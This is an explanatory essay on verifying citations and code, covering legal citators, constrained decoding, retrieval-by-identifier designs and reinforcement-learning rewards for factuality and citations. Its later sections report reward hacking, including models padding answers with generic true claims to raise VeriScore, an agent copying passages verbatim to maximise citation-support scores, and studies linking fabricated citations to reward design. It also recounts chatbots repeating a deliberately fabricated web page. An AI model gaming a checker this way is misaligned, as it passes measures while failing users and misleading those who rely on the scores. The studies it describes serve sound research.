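In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the US Supreme Court told judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled that decision on June 28, 2024. A brief that correctly presented the *Chevron* rule as current law on June 27 was wrong the next day, even though its text hadn't changed. The Court added that earlier decisions did not lose their force merely because they relied on *Chevron*, so even a famous overruling doesn't produce a simple list of valid and invalid cases.

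Lawyers check a case's status with a *citator*, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and labels how each one treats it. A later court may follow the case, limit it, criticise it or overrule it. The main American citators are Shepard's (LexisNexis) and KeyCite (Westlaw). Bloomberg Law has one called BCite.

The legal citators Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite often disagree about whether a later case treated an earlier one negatively. Legal Tech Monitor describes a 2018 study in which the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases where at least one of the three had labelled the treatment negative. All three agreed that it was negative for only 53 pairs, or 15%. Hellyer then judged the labels, counting both missed and wrongly described negative treatments as failures. The failure rate was 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite.

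These rates apply only to pairs that at least one of the three citators labelled negative. Hellyer left out the rest, which are probably the great majority and mostly uncontroversial, so the study couldn't count any negative treatment that all three missed. The services may also have improved since 2018.

John Rizner, who led the development of a competing citator at Filevine, made a more recent comparison. For *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, Westlaw listed 28 reported decisions with negative treatment and Lexis listed 13. Rizner put the overlap at about 41%, which fits 12 shared decisions out of 29. If so, a lawyer using only Lexis would have missed 16 of the 29, and a lawyer using only Westlaw would have missed one. Rizner has a product to sell, and one case is weak evidence about the services in general, but it shows why the choice of database matters.

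The disagreement arises because compiling a citator takes more judgment than compiling a list of retractions. One publisher decides whether to retract an article and announces it, but a later court often weakens a precedent without saying so. Somebody then has to read the new decision and judge what it does to the old one. A status check in law therefore involves the same kind of reading as a support check, and careful readers can disagree about it.

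Citators also depend on one court citing another. Rizner gives the example of a 1985 decision and a 2005 decision that contradict each other but never mention each other, so nothing connects them in a network of citations. Filevine's citator starts from a passage the lawyer highlights and also searches for decisions with similar reasoning, which could find such a conflict. But Rizner confirmed that a lawyer who checked one passage might not learn that a higher court had reversed the decision on an unrelated point.

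### Current, correctly cited and wrong

A work can exist, support the sentence that cites it and have a clean record, and still be mistaken. Before the correction appeared, İlter's preprint about AI survey papers gave a mistaken figure of 17.0%. A perfect checker would have passed a sentence citing the preprint for that figure, because the preprint contained the figure and was not on any list of retractions.

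A source can also be deliberately false. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by how well they eat hot dogs. The journalist made up everything on the page, including a championship in South Dakota, and claimed first place. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. A chatbot that cited the page would have reported its source accurately.

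The Decoder describes a similar error with a scholarly source. Google's AI Overview presented "Kyloren syndrome" as a medical fact, although the term comes from a parody article about mitochondria and is named after a *Star Wars* villain. ChatGPT's search identified the article as satire. A good reader can therefore catch some false sources, particularly when the text makes the satire clear.

In other cases two serious sources conflict and neither is obviously wrong, as with the two large audits of biomedical papers. Topaz and colleagues counted 4,046 fabricated references over 38 months, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. One writer could cite the first study to say that invented references are very rare in biomedicine, another could cite the second to say that there are thousands every month, and both sentences would pass a support check.

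A likely cause of the roughly 27-fold gap between their rates is that Topaz's team excluded references without an identifier. According to a MedPage Today article that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, the identifier had to be a PubMed number. A nonexistent paper has no PubMed number, so an invented reference can carry one only if the number belongs to another paper or is made up. For the exclusion to explain the whole gap, about 26 of every 27 invented references would have to lack a number. That is plausible, but neither study shows it. Testing it would require checking a random sample of the excluded references by hand.

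A citation identifies who made a claim and where to find it, so a reader can examine the methods or look for a better study. Whether the claim is true depends on the evidence behind the source, which a citation checker usually cannot examine.

### Fixing the version

A compiler's rules change too. Java 21 added `getFirst()` to lists, so `scores.getFirst()` was an error in Java 17 and is now valid. In Python 2, dividing one whole number by another dropped the fraction, so a correct formula for the mean of 4 and 5 returned 4, while in Python 3 it returns 4.5.

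But these changes come in numbered releases with published lists of what is different, and a programmer can choose when to adopt them. If a project's settings specify Java 17, the compiler will reject `getFirst()` today and in five years. The programmer can lock the versions of the project's packages in the same way. A new error then appears only after somebody changes the code or the settings.

Authors can do part of this with sources. A reference can name the first version of İlter's preprint, which will always contain the figure of 17.0%, so a support check on it will give the same result every time. An auditor can save a dated copy of a database or retraction list so that later readers can repeat the check and see how old its result is. A writer can add "as of August 2025" to an estimate to show its age.

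A program fixed to Java 17 has to satisfy only the rules of Java 17, because it will run under those rules. People who check citations can't fix the facts to a date in the same way. A doctor who relied on a saved copy of the literature from 2009 would find no retraction of Wakefield's paper, but a patient who asks about the vaccine needs advice that is right today.

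## Using the check while the model is writing

The checks described so far examine finished text. Software can also apply them earlier, by sending errors back to the model for another attempt, blocking invalid text as the model produces it, or rewarding the model during training for output that passes. Developers use all three methods for code, and each has a counterpart for citations.

### Sending the error back

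As Willison noted, a coding agent can read the error caused by an invented method and try again without human help. This repair loop works well because the compiler returns a result within seconds, costs almost nothing to run, identifies the faulty line and produces the same result for the same code. The library's list of methods also narrows the possible repairs.

Some models use a compiler's error message much better than others. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, gave six open models 292 faulty programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with a type checker, along with the compiler's error message for each program. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, left 194 programs unable to compile, while the two best models each left 36. One of those two, Qwen2.5 32B, fixed 65% of the programs so that they passed their tests.

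The check also has to come from outside the model. *PackMonitor* tested five small models that reviewed their own package recommendations without consulting a list. The share of invented names fell by only 10% to 40%, depending on the model.

A citation lookup is also fast and takes little compute, but its result is often less useful for making corrections. The QSYM reference, which had the right title and five wrong authors, would be easy to repair because the model could copy the authors from the database record. A result of "not found" doesn't show which part of a reference is wrong or what should replace it, and the reference may be correct anyway. If the model treats every "not found" as an error, it will delete the historian's correctly cited book from 1974 along with the invented references. The result can also change from one day to the next if a database goes down or adds a record.

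Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested a repair loop for web addresses. Their program, urlhealth, requests each address the model cites and returns one of four verdicts:

- "Live" means that the page loads.
- "Dead" means that the page is missing but the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, has an old copy.
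- "Likely hallucinated" means that the page is missing and the archive has no copy.
- "Unknown" covers everything else, such as sites that block automated visitors.

Three models answered 435 questions and could call the program without limit. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final addresses were broken.

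These results probably look somewhat better than they are. The program marked between 10% and 20% of the addresses "unknown", and when Rao and colleagues opened 600 of those in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applies to Claude's unknown addresses, about 2% of all the addresses it proposed were dead but not counted as dead. GPT-5.1 also proposed only 11 addresses per question, compared with 46 in a larger experiment without the program. Leaving out doubtful links is one way to pass the check and is often sensible, but it may also remove good sources. The program doesn't test whether a live page supports the sentence that cites it.

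### Blocking invalid text

*Constrained decoding* prevents the model from making a mistake, whereas a repair loop has the model correct the mistake afterwards. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities and checks it against a rule. If the token would break the rule, the software sets its probability to zero and picks again.

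An ordinary compiler can't do this check, because it would reject almost any half-written program. The software has to determine whether the text so far can still become a valid program. If *L* is the set of all valid programs, then a partial text *s* is acceptable when there is some continuation *s*′ such that

*s* followed by *s*′ is in *L*

Earlier systems applied this test to grammar, but only about 6% of the compilation errors that Mündler and colleagues found were grammar errors. They built a system that also tracks types. In one of their examples, a program has converted text into a number called `num`, and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` requires text. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but doesn't compile. The new system searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and blocks continuations that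 cannot lead to the required type.

The researchers tested the system on two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, in which models wrote TypeScript from a description or translated it from Python. Compilation errors fell by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Because the system covers only part of TypeScript, the researchers applied it only to programs that had failed without it, and the figures estimate what a complete version would achieve. Most of the remaining errors came from programs the model never finished writing. In one, the system kept CodeLlama from calling a nonexistent `.sort` method on a number, and the model instead wrote a useless chain of `.toString()` calls until it ran out of space.

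Correctness improved much less. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% when models wrote from a description and 5.0% when they translated. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the system removed 59 compilation errors from 636 programs, but only about seven more programs passed. The results were better for the larger Gemma 2 27B, where 17 of the 26 programs rescued from compilation errors across the two sets passed. Blocking an error often produces a working program when the model can otherwise solve the problem. When it can't, the program tends to compile but do the wrong thing.

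### Blocking invented packages

*PackMonitor* uses the same technique for package names. It compiles PyPI's list, which had 706,618 names at the time, into an *automaton*, a map of which letters can follow each beginning of a name. When the model starts a `pip install` command, the software uses the automaton to block every token that would not continue a listed name. It allows a space or a new line only after a complete name. Because a token can contain several letters, the software checks each letter in turn.

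With this system, none of the five models tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), invented any package names. Without it, between 3% and 8% of their package recommendations were invented. Generation took 7% to 28% longer, and the models solved exactly as many ordinary programming tasks as before. An earlier remedy, further training on answers without invented packages, had reduced DeepSeek-Coder's score on the same tasks from 72.6% to 45.7%, and the model still invented some names.

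However, the guarantee covers only `pip install` commands, so a model can still invent a package name in an import line or in a file that lists a project's packages.

### Citing by identifier

Blocking every unlisted title in the same way would be a mistake, because no list contains all real works. Academic search tools use a smaller list instead, made up of the documents they have just retrieved. Tay describes a typical design:

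1. The tool searches its collection and labels each passage it finds, for example R1, R2 and R3.
2. The model writes its answer and cites only these labels.
3. Ordinary code checks that every label in the answer belongs to a retrieved passage. If one does not, the model has to try again.
4. Code replaces each label with the full reference from the database.

In this version, the third step is a repair loop. A tool could also block wrong labels while the model is writing, as *PackMonitor* does with package names. The check gives a definite answer because the tool made the list itself and the list is complete. The model cannot invent an author, title or year because it never writes one.

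A model that searches the web first can still get a reference wrong if it writes the reference itself. Rao and colleagues examined ten models and research agents with web search, all from 2025 or earlier, and found that 3% to 13% of the addresses they cited were missing from both the web and the Wayback Machine. Some of these may have been real pages that nobody archived. But for four of OpenAI's models, none of the broken addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that the models were making them up.

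Consensus and Undermind appear to use a design like this. Tay checked 100 references from them, and none was fabricated. Three of the seven false alarms described earlier were references without a DOI, for which the checking service could compare only titles. Another 14 references had small errors, such as a different year. With none fabricated in 100, the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 3%, and Tay calls the test small and informal. The much larger test of OpenEvidence had a similar result.

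The errors that remained came from the databases, which sometimes merge two versions of a paper or record a title incorrectly. If a database included fake papers, the tools would cite those too. The design also needs a bounded collection of documents with trustworthy records. Tay thinks general chatbots that search the open web can't easily adopt this design.

### Real but wrong

Blocking unlisted package names guarantees that the model names a listed package, and requiring citations by identifier guarantees that it cites a document from the collection, but neither guarantees that it picks the right one. Both methods can also hide mistakes, because a model that would otherwise have invented a name or source, which a simple lookup would have caught, may instead give a real but wrong one.

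*PackMonitor*'s leading example of an invented package name is `google-protobuf`. Python code imports Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging data, as `google.protobuf`, but the package is called `protobuf`. Normally, pip would report that `google-protobuf` doesn't exist, and the developer would look for the right name. *PackMonitor* stops the model from finishing the invented name, but the model may already have written `google-` by then. Because it can't go back, it can only finish with a real name that begins that way. It might end up with `google-pasta`, a package for rewriting Python code, which pip installs without an error.

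The script will usually fail when it tries to import Protocol Buffers, which gives the developer a second chance to notice that the installation command names the wrong package. However, some other packages, such as TensorFlow, install `protobuf` for their own use. If one of them is already installed, the script runs normally, and only someone who reads the command will see the mistake.

A citation offers no such second chance. Suppose somebody asks a research tool whether the supplement from the earlier example prevents falls in adults. The tool retrieves the study of women over 65 as R1, and two papers about other supplements as R2 and R3. The model can cite only these three, so it writes "The supplement prevents falls in adults" and adds R1. The code confirms that R1 was retrieved and fills in the correct authors, journal and DOI. A chatbot working from memory might have invented a convincing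 trial, but a database search would have failed to find it. Here the reference passes every existence check, so somebody has to read the study to discover that it doesn't support the sentence.

A tool can reduce this risk by letting the model leave a sentence uncited or say that it found no evidence. It can also add a support check, with the limits described earlier. Tay points out that a model may cite R1 for a statement it drew from R2. Further checks can catch this, but it is harder to detect when a model cites the right paper and overstates the paper's findings.

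### Rewarding what a checker accepts

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. When the answers are code, the program can score them by running tests, and might give 1 to code that passes and 0 to code that fails. A computer can repeat this millions of times without anyone reading the code.

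The model learns to pass the tests, which it can sometimes do without solving the problem. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites an audit that found 16% of 1,968 tasks from five collections used to evaluate models were exploitable. When developers discover such a gap, they can at least write better tests.

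Factual answers have no equivalent of a test run. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, a program that checks an answer claim by claim against web searches. The original took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, so they built a version that takes less than five seconds. If an answer contains *T* claims and the program finds support for *F* of them, the basic reward is

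*F* / (*T* + 1)

A single correct claim earns 1/2, and 50 correct claims without a mistake earn 50/51. Chen and colleagues also tried adding a reward for detail, which grows with the number of supported claims, and a reward for relevance, which the model earns if a judge prefers its answer to the original model's. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

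| What the reward included | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% by definition |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Accuracy, relevance and a large reward for detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The most accurate model gave the least useful answers because it had learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance largely solved this problem with little loss of accuracy. Almost a third of the claims still lacked support,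 and since no person checked the results, some of the improvement may reflect habits that score well on VeriScore.

For short questions, a reward can also encourage a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* earns *p* on average by guessing, so guessing earns more than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above 10%. If a wrong answer scored −1, guessing would earn more only when *p* is above 55%. A model trained to cite sources has a similar choice between giving a doubtful reference and giving none.

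### Rewarding citations

The easiest features of a citation to reward have little to do with whether it is any good. One part of the reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a training method for research agents, is

*R* = *Q*(0.7 + 0.1*d* + 0.2*n*)

*Q* is high if the labels belong to retrieved passages and the cited statements are not trivially short. *d* measures how evenly the citations are spread through the answer, and *n* grows with the number of different passages cited, up to six. Citing six passages instead of one adds about 0.17 to the score, even if the five extra passages are irrelevant. A model can earn this part of the reward without supporting any of its claims, but it can't earn the whole reward this way because *DEEPRUBRIC* scores the content separately.

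Naboulsi tested whether rewards of this kind might explain why models invent references. The study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models that developers had trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like. In the further-trained models, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated or misattributed citation from 34% to 74%. An analysis that followed the original plan exactly gave a smaller rise, from 32% to 57%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had less effect. In the base models, the share fell from 9% to below 1%, though these models rarely cited anything.

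Naboulsi also trained a scoring program on surface features alone, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. An evaluator who counts sources without opening them would therefore reward the models that fabricate more. This is consistent with reward hacking but doesn't prove it, because the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's more specific prediction, that further training would increase fabrication most for real but obscure works, was wrong. Settling whether reward hacking is the cause would require changing the reward during training. The absolute rates are also a poor guide to everyday use, since the models had no search tool and a third of the questions were designed to have no correct citation.

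Some training methods guard against such shortcuts. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search agent, first received separate rewards for a correct answer and for correct formatting. Its formatting improved steadily, while its accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. When correct formatting earned a reward only if the answer was also correct, both improved. A similar rule could reward a citation's form only if the source supports the sentence, but the training would then need a reliable way to check that support.

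Models can exploit a support check too. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent partly by rewarding it for citations that support its claims. The paper describes copying passages word for word as a way to maximise the score, since a source always supports its own sentences. During training, a language model compares the agent's answers and writes new scoring rules, including penalties for tricks like this. The finished agent scored much higher than before on a test that includes citation quality. But continuing one training run with and without the citation reward gave about the same results, so most of the gain seems to have come from the other scoring rules.

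*ATTRICITE* (2026) avoids the support check by treating the citations in published papers as the correct answers. The model sees a passage with its citation removed, searches for papers and must choose one from the results. It is rewarded only if it chooses the paper the original author cited. This is as quick to score as a test of a program, and the model can't earn the reward by inventing a reference or adding extra ones. But several papers may support the same passage, and the model gets no reward for choosing a different good one. It also gets the full reward for reproducing an author's mistake, and such mistakes were common long before language models.
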